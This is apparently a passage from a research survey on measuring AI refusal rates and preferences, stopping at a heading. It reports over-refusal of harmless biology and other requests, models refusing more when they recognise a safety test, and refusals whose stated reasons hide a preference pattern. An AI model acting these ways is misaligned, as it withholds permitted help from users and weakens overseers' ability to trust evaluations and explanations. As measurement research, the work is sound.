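Let w(x) be the share of request x in the test set and r(x) the chance that the model declines it. The expected refusal rate is

R = Σ w(x) × r(x)

Two models can have the same rate and refuse different things. In this invented example, both decline 20% of all requests:

| Type of request | Share of the set | Model A declines | Model B declines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
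| Harmless | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| Borderline | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Harmful | 20% | 85% | 20% |

If the researcher changed the shares to 10%, 10% and 80%, model A's rate would rise to 69% and model B's would stay at 20%, although neither model had changed.

Something similar happens with real models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests about protein design. Each set of three requests posed the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated microbe. Requests of the third kind are called dual-use because they have both legitimate and harmful uses. MiniMax M2.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly equal overall refusal rates, at 8.5% and 7.8%. But on dual-use requests, MiniMax gave a full answer 64.7% of the time and Gemini only 16.2%. Gemini usually gave a partial answer,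 which doesn't count as a refusal.

The chance r(x) also depends on the sampling settings. Suppose the first token determines whether a model declines, and at temperature 1 the model declines each request in a set with probability 0.6. Sampled replies then give a refusal rate of about 60%, while greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, gives 100%. If the probability were 0.4, sampling would give about 40% and greedy decoding would give 0%.

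In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. Even at temperature 0, labels changed for 5% to 12% of requests because of rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistent judging.

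These figures partly reflect the number of samples. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 replies won't be a refusal. How evenly the labels are split is a better guide. For Llama 3.1 8B, the most common label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 replies in 89% of requests about copyrighted material, but in none of those about self-harm. The model responded more consistently to the self-harm requests, which an overall refusal rate doesn't show.

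### What counts as a refusal

Researchers use different rules to decide whether a reply is a refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) counts a reply as a refusal if the assistant says in it that it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked. *HealMed* (2026), a study of medical questions, also requires that the reply contain no substantive information. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) counts any reply that withholds the core of what the user wanted, even if it appears helpful. The table applies the three rules to 100 invented replies.

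| Reply | Number | Says it declines | Says it declines and gives no information | Withholds the core |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full answer | 70 | no | no | no |
| "I can't help with that" and nothing more | 12 | yes | yes | yes |
| "I can't help with that", then the information | 6 | yes | no | no |
| A safe alternative, without saying it declines | 8 | no | no | yes |
| General advice that avoids the question | 4 | no | no | yes |
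| **Refusal rate** | | **18%** | **12%** | **24%** |

In *RefusalBench*, the overall refusal rate was 30.2% when only explicit refusals and deflections counted as refusals. Including partial answers and replies with no usable content raised it to 47.3%. The choice of definition hardly affected the ranking of the models, so it matters most for estimating how often a model withholds help.

Judges can also disagree when they apply the same rule. Larsen had two models label the same 17,520 replies from Llama 3.1 8B. The refusal rate was 83.1% according to Llama 3.1 70B and 79.3% according to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

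If a judge recognizes a share s of real refusals and mislabels a share f of other replies as refusals, then

measured rate = s × R + f × (1 − R)

Suppose s is 0.95 and f is 0.03. A model that actually declines 80% of harmful requests gets a measured rate close to that, 76.6%. But a model that declines 2% of harmless requests gets 4.8%, more than twice the true rate. These errors matter most in studies of harmless requests, where real refusals are rare. Researchers can estimate s and f from replies that people have labelled, then solve the equation for R.

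### Why a model declines

Even a perfect judge could show only that the model declined, not why. The cause may be an aversion to the harm, a trained response to alarming words, an inability to do the task, an instruction from whoever runs the assistant, or a filter outside the model.

It is easy to confuse a model that is unable to answer with one that is unwilling. A model that doesn't give a stranger's home address may be protecting the person's privacy, or may not know the address. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that models represent these two kinds of refusal partly separately. Refusals referred more to what the model didn't know when the researchers strengthened the representation linked to missing knowledge, and more to safety when they strengthened the other. This is some evidence that the reason a model gives can help to classify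 its refusals.

Instructions and context can change a model's refusal rate substantially. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) added a prefix about a supreme court to harmless requests that mention violence. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 13% to 54% in German and from 15% to 40% in French, while Qwen 3 refused almost nothing with or without the prefix. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface without a system prompt. A researcher who tests a model only with or only without such a prompt could mistake the prompt's effect for a property of the model.

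When a product uses a filter, a refusal may not come from the language model at all. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 The System Card*, Fable and Mythos are the same model, except that Fable has additional classifiers, which are separate programs that screen content. If Fable refused a request that Mythos answered under the same settings, the classifiers would be the likely reason.

Filters also complicate comparisons between companies. In *RefusalBench*, Anthropic's models refused every dual-use request, and 99.8% of their refusals cited safety policy. Weidener and colleagues think this uniformity suggests a few standard refusal messages rather than case-by-case reasoning, so they attribute the result to Anthropic's whole service, including any filters, not just the model.

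A model's score can depend on how testers handle filtered requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in one set of tests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. One testing company included the older model's answers in its scores. Another published two sets of scores, one with those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

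Researchers test whether a model responds to harm or only to alarming words by giving it harmful requests and harmless ones that sound similar. "How do I kill a frozen program?" contains a violent verb but asks for ordinary computer help, so refusing it is an *over-refusal*. Two widely used collections are XSTest, which has 250 handwritten harmless requests and matching unsafe ones, and OR-Bench, which has 80,000 prompts and a separate set of harmful requests.

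Zhang and colleagues measured how single words affect refusal in eight open-weight models, including recent Qwen and Gemma models. They took harmless OR-Bench requests that a model had refused and replaced one word with a synonym not associated with harm. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points, so rewording alone can't explain the result.

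They also added one of ten highly alarming words to harmless requests that Qwen3.5-4B otherwise almost never refused. The refusal rate rose 37 percentage points more than it did with neutral words. In nearly all the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so the word seems to have changed what the model thought the user wanted. A model averse to harm could also have responded this way, so the increase doesn't show that the refusals were a reflex.

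*RefusalBench* instead keeps the task the same and varies the danger. These results are for some of the leading models of May 2026:

| Model | Refuses harmless requests | Refuses dual-use requests | Difference | Refuses clearly harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 points | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 points | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 points | 100% |
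| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 points | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 points | 96.0% |

Kimi had the highest overall refusal rate of the 19 models, but it barely distinguished harmless requests from dual-use ones. Grok refused about half as often overall and distinguished them best. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as Opus 4.6, which refused 33.3%. Both refused every dual-use request, so the increase was mostly over-refusals. A stricter filter could have caused the increase without any change in the model's values.

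The last column comes from a separate set of 15 requests that any well-aligned model should refuse. Gemini refused nearly all of them, so its low refusal rate on dual-use requests doesn't mean it answers dangerous requests indiscriminately. The dual-use requests described legitimate research, and Gemini may have classified most of them as acceptable to answer at least in part.

The comparison doesn't fully control for wording, because the names of the proteins and organisms change with the danger. A model could respond to the name of a notorious microbe regardless of what the user might do with the answer. But names alone can't explain why, for harmless human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. Weidener and colleagues suggest that refusals depend on how directly someone could use the result to cause harm,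 though they can't rule out that the models are responding to keywords.

A model can have a low over-refusal rate on one set of requests and a very high one on another. Anthropic reports very low rates for Claude Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 on topics such as user wellbeing and political bias, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that an independent tester found Fable 5 refused almost 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

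### The probability of a refusal opening

Like the probabilities of option labels, the probability of a refusal opening is graded, so it shows how close the model came to refusing. Suppose a model answers two harmless requests, but its probability of beginning with "I'm sorry" or "I can't" was 0.001 for the first and 0.45 for the second. With one reply to each, the measured refusal rate is zero, although the model would often refuse the second request if asked again. The probability could also reveal a fall from 0.45 to 0.30 after further training. Detecting that fall reliably by counting refusals would take more than a hundred replies from each version of the model.

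Estimating a refusal rate from the probabilities of refusal openings works best when refusals begin in only a few ways. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72% of GPT-4o's unexplained refusals were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Newer models vary their wording more and tend to give reasons, so a researcher would have to add up the probabilities of many openings and would probably still miss some.

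An opening also doesn't determine the rest of the reply. The full probability of a refusal is

P(refusal) = P(opening) × P(refusal | opening) + P(other opening) × P(refusal | other opening)

Suppose a refusal opening has probability 0.30 and leads to a refusal 95% of the time, while 10% of replies with other openings also turn into refusals. The overall refusal rate is then (0.30 × 0.95) + (0.70 × 0.10), or 0.355. The opening's probability is a reasonable approximation of that rate here, but it would be a much worse one for a model that often says "I'm sorry to hear that" in sympathy before giving advice, or one that discusses a request at length before declining.

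Partial answers are a bigger problem. In *RefusalBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro explicitly declined 6.4% of dual-use requests, but deflected 10.6% and answered 64.3% in part. DeepSeek R1 declined none and answered 36.2% in part. The first few words of a reply can't show how much it will leave out. First-token readings in multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B declined every question in a section on moral scenarios when it wrote out its replies.

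### Languages and rewordings

If refusals reflect a value disposition, a model should refuse the same request at similar rates in different languages. *HealMed* put medical questions to four commercial models in nine languages. GPT-4o refused none in English or German, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. Each model gave 3,600 replies, or about 400 per language, so 2% is only about eight replies. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall and Gemini-3-Flash refused none, so the gap had nearly disappeared in the newer models.

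Some differences in refusal rates between languages come from the measurement. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) uses the same 100 requests in English and Somali and tests whether those refused in only one language are refused more often in English or in Somali. Using the same requests rules out the mix of requests as a cause, but the judge may still be less accurate in one language. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, asked native speakers to check a judge's labels in five Indian languages. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was between 0.85 and 0.91 in four languages and 0.56 in Telugu, where four requests accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements.

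Rewording a request within one language can matter even more. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) produced 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. The estimated chance of a harmful reply could change by several orders of magnitude, even though the rewordings generally kept the same meaning. Most of the probabilities were so low that a handful of replies would have contained only refusals. A model can therefore appear to treat all versions of a request alike even when it is a thousand times more likely to comply with one than with another.

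### Behaviour too rare to count

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in all of 100 samples. If its true chance of complying is p, the probability of seeing only refusals is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That probability is 5% when p is 0.0295, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3%. For n samples, all refusals, the upper bound is roughly 3/n. Ruling out a compliance rate above one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 samples, all refusals.

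Published studies have the same limitation. In *SomaliBench Eval*, two results of 100 refusals out of 100 each have a 95% interval that extends down to 96%. In *RefusalBench*, several models refused the clearly harmful requests 75 times out of 75, which gives a lower limit of 95.1%. That limit may be too high, because the calculation treats the replies as independent. They came from only 15 requests, each sent five times, and repeated refusals of one request are weak evidence of how the model would respond to a new one.

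Output probabilities make it possible to estimate much rarer behaviour. Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*, a standard statistical method. They draw replies from an altered copy of the model that produces the behaviour more often, then correct for the alteration:

estimated probability = (1/k) Σ h(y) × p(y)/q(y)

Here k is the number of sampled replies, h(y) is 1 if reply y shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and p(y) and q(y) are its probabilities under the original and altered models. Suppose 10 of 100 replies from the altered model show the behaviour, and each is one thousandth as probable under the original. The estimate is 10 × 0.001/100, or one in 10,000.

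The researchers checked the method on five small open-weight models by comparing its estimates with counts from 10,000 ordinary samples per request. The estimates generally matched the counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The counts also showed that testing one reply per request can miss many requests that sometimes get harmful replies. With one greedy reply per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 requests, but with 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them.

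The check is weakest for the rarest behaviour, because 10,000 samples can't confirm an estimate of one in a billion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score estimates of probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Angell and colleagues' method also requires access to the model's internal workings, so outside researchers can't apply it to most commercial models.

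A related approach predicts how a model will behave across many more requests than researchers can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of an undesired output for each request and studied how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of misuse cases. Most of their experiments used the probability of one particular harmful text or keyword, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other ways of expressing the same content.

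A one in 10,000 chance of a harmful reply matters to developers because a million such requests a day would produce about 100 harmful replies. It is weaker evidence about the model's values, because sampling occasionally picks an unlikely first word, which can lead to a harmful reply even when the model has a strong and otherwise stable tendency to refuse.

### Recognizing a test

A refusal rate measured in a test may not apply to ordinary use if the model behaves differently when it recognizes the test. Garg and colleagues examined this by adding notes to harmful and harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. The table shows how much each note changed the average refusal rate of four open-weight models, compared with no note.

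| Content of the note | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company logs replies to improve its service | +2.5 points | +0.4 points |
| An AI safety team reviews the logged replies | +7.1 points | +1.8 points |
| The conversation is a scored safety test | +13.8 points | +3.9 points |

Announcing a safety test raised refusal of harmful requests in every model and language. But telling a model about a test isn't the same as the model recognizing one on its own. The announcement also suggests what the operator wants, so it may work partly as an instruction to be cautious.

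*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) examined cases in which models mentioned a test in their reasoning. It compared replies that continued after the remark with new continuations generated from just before it. A remark about a safety test raised the refusal rate by 3.9 points, while a remark about a capabilities test had no significant effect. The comparison included only continuations that didn't mention a test again, which may have made the two groups differ in other ways.

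When a model remarks that it is being tested and then refuses, the remark may not be what causes the refusal. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) identified parts of the reasoning model QwQ-32B whose activity changed when it wrote about being tested. Suppressing that activity almost eliminated such remarks and also reduced refusals, even in replies that contained no remark. The loss of the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals, while about half came from those parts' direct contribution to refusing. Recognizing a test and refusing can therefore occur together because the same parts of the model contribute to both, without the model reasoning that it should behave well because it is being watched.

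The effect on behaviour may also be small in some models. Anthropic reports that the effects on Claude Sonnet 5 have been modest so far, even though it mentions being tested much more often than earlier models and its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the difference in compliance exceeded 1% in only 5 of 25 models.

Researchers could check whether recognizing a test changes how often a model refuses by comparing its refusals in the test with its refusals of similar requests from real users, using the same system prompt, filters and judge. Discarding every reply that mentions a test isn't enough, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

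## Whether measured preferences predict behaviour

Most measures of a model's values, apart from refusal rates, use answers to hypothetical questions. If such answers reflect a value disposition, they should help predict how the model writes, advises people and carries out tasks. Several research groups tested this in 2026, with mixed results.

### Stated and revealed preferences

A *stated preference* is what someone says they would choose, and a *revealed preference* is what they choose when they have to act on it. The two often differ in people, as when a shopper says that animal welfare matters most but buys the cheapest eggs. By this definition, the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted describe stated preferences, because the models never had to act on their answers.

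Some researchers use "revealed" more loosely, for any choice in a detailed scenario. One earlier study compared a model's answer to a general question about sacrificing one life to save five with its choice in a story where it controls a runaway trolley, and treated the choice in the story as its revealed preference. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the story is also hypothetical, since a model would be unlikely to infer that it was steering a real trolley.

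### Offering models what they prefer

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, published by Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman in June 2026, tests whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, to choose between outcomes in four areas: saving people of different nationalities, saving people of different religions, saving animals, and adopting government policies. Thurstonian utilities fitted to these choices predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and area.

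The researchers then told each model that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome as the prize if its entry won. The entries were persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each model wrote every entry twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models, which were not told the prizes, judged which entry was better. The researchers showed them each pair in both orders and used the majority verdict.

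Across 8,400 such pairs, the entry with the preferred prize won 51.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The 95% interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, which rules out a large effect but not a small one. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

Zhou and Ackerman ran three more comparisons to check that the judges could detect better work and that the models could produce it:

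| Difference between the two prompts | Version whose wins are counted | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred or dispreferred prize | preferred prize | 51.2% |
| With or without a plea for maximum effort | with the plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "world-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | harmful cause | 40.5% |

The plea for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations. It also changed features of the text that software could count, such as length. Reports on technical failures were 66 words longer on average with the plea, but only 1.6 words longer with a preferred prize, which is indistinguishable from no change.

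Zhou and Ackerman also ruled out some simple explanations for the missing effect. If the prizes had been too weak, a bigger difference in utility should have produced a bigger difference in quality, but it didn't. The models also had room to improve, since the plea for effort easily improved on the ordinary prompt, although the preferred prizes did not. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

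### Whether output quality is a fair test

Someone can prefer one outcome without working harder for it. A good surgeon operates as carefully on a rival as on a friend, so you can't tell from the quality of her work whom she would rather save. Developers train assistants to write well on any topic, and this training could remove any link between a model's preferences and its effort. A reader raised this objection in the comments on *do llms have desires*, Ackerman's blog post about the experiments.

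The plea for effort led the models to write entries that the judges liked better, but this doesn't answer the objection. The plea is an instruction, and post-trained models follow instructions, so a model that writes a longer and more elaborate essay when told to use maximum care may just be doing what the user asked. The comparison shows that the test can detect an improvement, but not that any prize could cause one.

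The harmful causes are more informative. The models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something such as bioweapons research, even though the prompt did not ask for worse work. So an outcome can affect quality, at least when developers have probably trained the model to avoid that outcome. But the drop in quality may be a weaker form of refusal. Some models declined to write for the harmful causes at all, and the researchers removed those replies. The same training could have produced the poor entries that remained, which would make them evidence of an aversion to taking part in harm rather than a general tendency to do better work for preferred outcomes.

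The models might also have recognised that the competition was fictional. In reply to a comment, Ackerman noted that the harmful causes did have an effect in the same fictional competition. Models also seldom expressed suspicion when they wrote out their reasoning. Both points are reasonable, but a model trained to avoid bioweapons might react to the word even if it recognised the competition as fictional.

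The quality of a model's output can reveal a preference only in tasks where quality varies. Before choosing the writing tasks, the researchers tried an earlier plea for effort on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, and scores didn't improve. Models apparently do as well as they can on such tests by default, so an unchanged score would have been little evidence of their motivation.

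The results are good evidence that fitted utilities don't measure how willing a model is to work for an outcome, but don't rule out that the utilities influence its decisions, such as which charity it recommends or which of two policies it helps a user defend.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested both decisions and performance. They asked five unnamed leading models to choose between 72 possible donation recipients in all 2,556 pairs. As a check, each model also ranked 36 of the recipients in a single reply. These rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with those from the pairwise choices.

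The researchers then asked for advice in new conversations. When a user asked which of two recipients to support, the models' recommendations correlated with their own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. No prompt included an instruction to use these preferences, although the prompt for pairs described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use them.

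The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients that ranked lower in their measured preferences. The researchers repeated each request until the model gave a usable answer, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. A model that declines with probability r each time needs 1/(1 − r) attempts on average, which is 2 if it declines half the time and 10 if it declines 90% of the time. The ranking by number of attempts correlated with the preference ranking at 0.57 to 0.83.

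The reasons the models gave for refusing could conceal this pattern. Three of the models nearly always called the choice a personal decision when they refused to advise on a favoured recipient. For the least favoured recipients, they gave that reason only 51% to 61% of the time and more often said they had to remain neutral. A user who received one such refusal could not tell from it that the model refused less often for recipients it preferred.

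To test performance, Slama and colleagues asked the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. On the larger of two question sets, accuracy rose with preference for the recipient in two models, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. One model showed a weak opposite trend, which was clearer on the smaller set, and two others showed no significant relationship.

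Even the correlation of 0.64 corresponds to a tiny effect. That model answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred. A correlation can be high even when the rise is this small, because it measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference. The researchers found no significant effect in longer tasks that required web searches, programming or finding security flaws, but they tested only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect.

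Asking for donation advice is similar to asking the original preference question, so the high correlations there are less impressive than they look. The model could answer both "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I support?" using its knowledge of which organisations people admire. Still, people ask assistants for such advice, and a measurement that predicts the answer is useful whatever its cause. Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for the performance results: training to be helpful may override the preferences, or the preferences may be learned associations that are too shallow to affect how a model works.

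### Choosing a task and then doing it

In an August 2026 paper, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues gave 20 models from ten providers two tasks at a time. Each model had to write "A" or "B" on the first line and then start the task it had picked. The researchers fitted a score to each task, along with a term for position bias. They needed this term because Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first of two work assignments by odds of 257 to 1.

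In one experiment, the models chose between a short version of a task and a version twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. For the same amount of text, models were usually more likely to pick the short version of a tedious task than of a creative one. This difference grew with the models' general capability.

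In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, with most of the questions taken from Quora. The models tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, with odds of about 6 to 1 against choosing them when other features were equal. They also avoided ethical judgments and product recommendations, and preferred explaining concepts.

Nearly every model preferred a group of 20 questions created for the study over every group of real ones, often by a wide margin. To create these questions, the researchers first told each model to write about any topic. A labelling model classified 84% of the 400 resulting essays as contemplative, and common themes included memory, attention and silence. The researchers then gave Llama 3.3 70B essays like these and had it write a casual question that could have prompted each one. For example, an essay on the hidden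 complexity of fungi became a question about what makes fungi so special.

Wang and colleagues call this a preference for leisure. They think it is unlikely to come directly from training, since developers reward models for solving practical problems and not for musing about silence. But they had no base models to compare, so they couldn't test whether the preference was already present after pretraining.

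The models have to do the task they choose, which makes these choices more realistic than answers to a questionnaire. But a choice has consequences for the model only if it has some stake in what it writes next, and whether it does is part of what researchers want to find out. The study measures which tasks models pick, but not whether they do those tasks better.

### A preferred activity or a pull towards likely text

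The free-writing result has at least two possible explanations. Models may favour reflection as an activity, in which case they would also choose it in other circumstances. Or they may choose whatever resembles the text they are most likely to produce, without favouring reflection itself. Because the questions were reconstructions of the models' own output, we would expect models to choose them under either explanation.

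The pull towards likely text can't work in the most obvious way. When a model picks question A and then answers it, the chain rule gives

P("A", then the answer) = P("A") × P(answer | "A")

The software samples the label before the answer, so a highly probable answer does not directly make its label more probable. Such an answer can favour its label only if the network already represents, while processing the two questions, that one of them leads to familiar material.

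The models tended to avoid longer lists of Roman numerals, even though a capable model can predict each numeral with near certainty once someone has asked for the list. So they probably don't just choose the task whose answer they can predict most confidently. If the models are drawn to likely text, it is more plausibly text that is likely after an open invitation to write, which lists of numerals are not.

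A crossed design could separate the two readings. For each question, researchers would generate the model's answer and calculate its average log probability per token when it follows the prompt "Write about anything you want". Call this number the answer's typicality. They would then choose questions so that reflective and practical ones are equally typical on average. These invented examples show the four kinds of question they would need:

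| | Typical of free writing | Untypical of free writing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reflective | What does silence teach us? | What do parking rules reveal about fairness? |
| Practical | How do I start keeping a journal? | How do I unblock a sink? |

The most informative comparison is between parking rules and the journal. A model that favours reflection should choose to write about parking rules, while a model drawn to its usual text should choose the journal. With many questions of each kind, researchers could estimate both influences at once:

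log-odds of x over y = a × (difference in reflectiveness) + t × (difference in typicality) + position bias

If *a* is clearly positive and *t* is near zero, the activity explains the choices. If *a* is near zero and *t* is not, the pull towards typical text explains them. People should write all the questions, because models tend to favour model-written text, and in the original study the favourite group was the only one written entirely by models.

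A clearly positive *a* could still come from a habit of picking questions that sound reflective. To check for this, researchers could show the practical question on the screen and make the model run several commands to open the reflective one. Commands don't resemble a contemplative essay, so a tendency to produce such text wouldn't lead the model to run them. If the instructions make clear that either question is acceptable, running the commands would suggest a preference for reflection.

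One result suggests that the models' shared preference for contemplation, if it exists, depends on the setting. The preference was much less apparent when Wang and colleagues gave the models free time with a command line and web access, which let them do something other than write. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

### Fitting preferences and errors together

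A choice can also depart from a model's preferences because the model makes a mistake. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026), published in October, presents a method called the Preference-Behavior Model that estimates preferences and errors at the same time.

In the test, three language models played three *social dilemmas*, games where self-interest can conflict with what is good for everyone. In the public goods game, each token a player contributes earns the group more than it costs, but the contributor loses money. In the collective-risk game, the players may suffer a loss unless their joint contributions reach a threshold. In the common-pool game, they draw on a shared resource that collapses if they take too much. Each model played up to five rounds against a scripted partner whose rule it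 was given, and chose a number from 0 to 10 in each round.

The preference part of the method gives every outcome a value. Apart from a constant scaling factor, it is

value = m × [(1 − a) × own money + a × partner's money] − q × (gap between the two) + v × (environmental result)

The weight *m* is the importance of money, and *a* is the share of *m* that goes to the partner's money. The weight *q* is positive for a player who dislikes inequality and negative for one who seeks it, and *v* is the importance of the environment. The absolute values of *m*, *q* and *v* must add up to 1.

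The behavioural part describes how a player with these preferences could fall short of the best choice:

- **Discounting.** Later rounds count for less than the current one.
- **Limited planning.** In a share ω of decisions, the player considers only the current round.
- **Choice noise.** The player tends to pick better actions but doesn't always pick the best. A precision β sets how reliably it does so.
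- **Repetition.** The player tends to repeat its previous action, or to avoid it, with strength b.
- **Lapses.** In a share ε of decisions, the player picks at random.

For a given planning horizon, the method makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × value + b) if it repeats the previous action, and to exp(β × value) if it doesn't. Combining the two horizons with lapses over the 11 possible actions gives

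P(action) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(action | all rounds) + ω × P(action | this round only)] + ε/11

The values for all rounds include discounting. Software then searches for the combinations of preferences and errors that make the observed choices most probable, taking into account assumptions about which combinations are plausible beforehand.

### Why different mixes fit the same choices

Results from such a method are hard to interpret because several combinations of preferences and errors can fit the same choices equally well. Suppose only money matters, and a model can give up 4 tokens so that its partner gains 8, which it does 30% of the time. Three different players would behave this way. One is selfish but often chooses badly. Another gives its partner's money a quarter of the weight it gives its own and chooses more reliably. The third is selfish and never misjudges an option, but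 picks at random 60% of the time.

| Player | Gives up 4, partner gains 8 | Gives up 4, partner gains 16 | Gives up 8, partner gains 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish and noisy (a = 0, β = 0.21) | 30% | 30% | 16% |
| Partly generous (a = 0.25, β = 0.85) | 30% | 70% | 3% |
| Selfish with lapses (a = 0, ε = 0.6) | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The first choice does not show which player made it. If the partner would gain more, only the partly generous player shares more often. If sharing requires giving up more, the noisy player shares less often, while the player with lapses shares as often as before. Researchers therefore need to vary the stakes, and Abels and colleagues created 500 versions of each game. They repeated 100 of these versions ten times for each model and set of instructions, which helps to measure noise and lapses.

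Some ambiguities remain however many choices a researcher collects. Doubling every preference weight and halving the precision would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the method fixes the total of the weights. Planning creates a similar problem in games with several rounds. A model with a preference for preserving the shared resource may still use it up if it looks only one round ahead, just as a model without that preference would. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting preferences and errors together doesn't uniquely separate them. Where several combinations fit the data, the result depends partly on assumptions about which are plausible, and their assumptions favour players that plan ahead and choose reliably.

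Position bias is an especially misleading error. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) estimated how much models would pay for hotel features when choosing rooms for a user. Several small models consistently took the first room on offer. Some of the resulting estimates implied that the model preferred higher prices, and the researchers left those models out of the results.

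Mistaken beliefs can look like preferences too. Suppose a model sends a patient for a scan. If it puts the chance of a tumour at 5%, its choice implies that it treats missing a tumour as at least 19 times as bad as an unnecessary scan. If it puts the chance at 50%, it need only treat the two mistakes as equally bad. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by prompting the model for its probabilities as well as its decisions, then estimating the weights on each kind of mistake that best explain the decisions.

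### From one game to another

Abels and colleagues compared the games with 15 elicitation tasks, ten of them established tasks from fields such as economics and psychology and five of their own design. In a typical task, the model decides how to divide money between itself and someone else. All three language models gave their own money and the other person's roughly equal weight in these tasks, but gave the partner's money almost no weight in the games. They also generally gave less weight to the environment in the games.

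Poor planning can't fully explain the difference, because even in the last round of a game, with no later rounds to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than the elicitation tasks predicted. Perhaps models give the answer people approve of when asked explicitly about sharing, but treat a game as something to win. The games also combined several objectives in one decision, and the study doesn't show which difference mattered.

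Preferences fitted in one game were more useful for predicting another. The researchers instructed the models to adopt 23 different sets of priorities, such as caring only about the environment, then fitted the method to one game and applied it unchanged to another. It usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as a perfect planner that knew the instructed priorities. It was less accurate than the planner when predicting the language model Qwen in the common-pool game, and when predicting another model, Muse, in the public goods game after being fitted to the common-pool game.

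This is some of the best evidence so far that a preference measured in one situation can carry over to another, but it has two limits. The predictions reused the error terms as well as the preferences, so part of the success may come from stable habits of choice. The priorities also came from instructions, so the test shows that models play an assigned role fairly consistently across games, but it doesn't show the same for whatever values they have without instructions. Even with instructions, the models' priorities sometimes changed with the game. Models told to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.42 in the common-pool game.

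### What models say about their own choices

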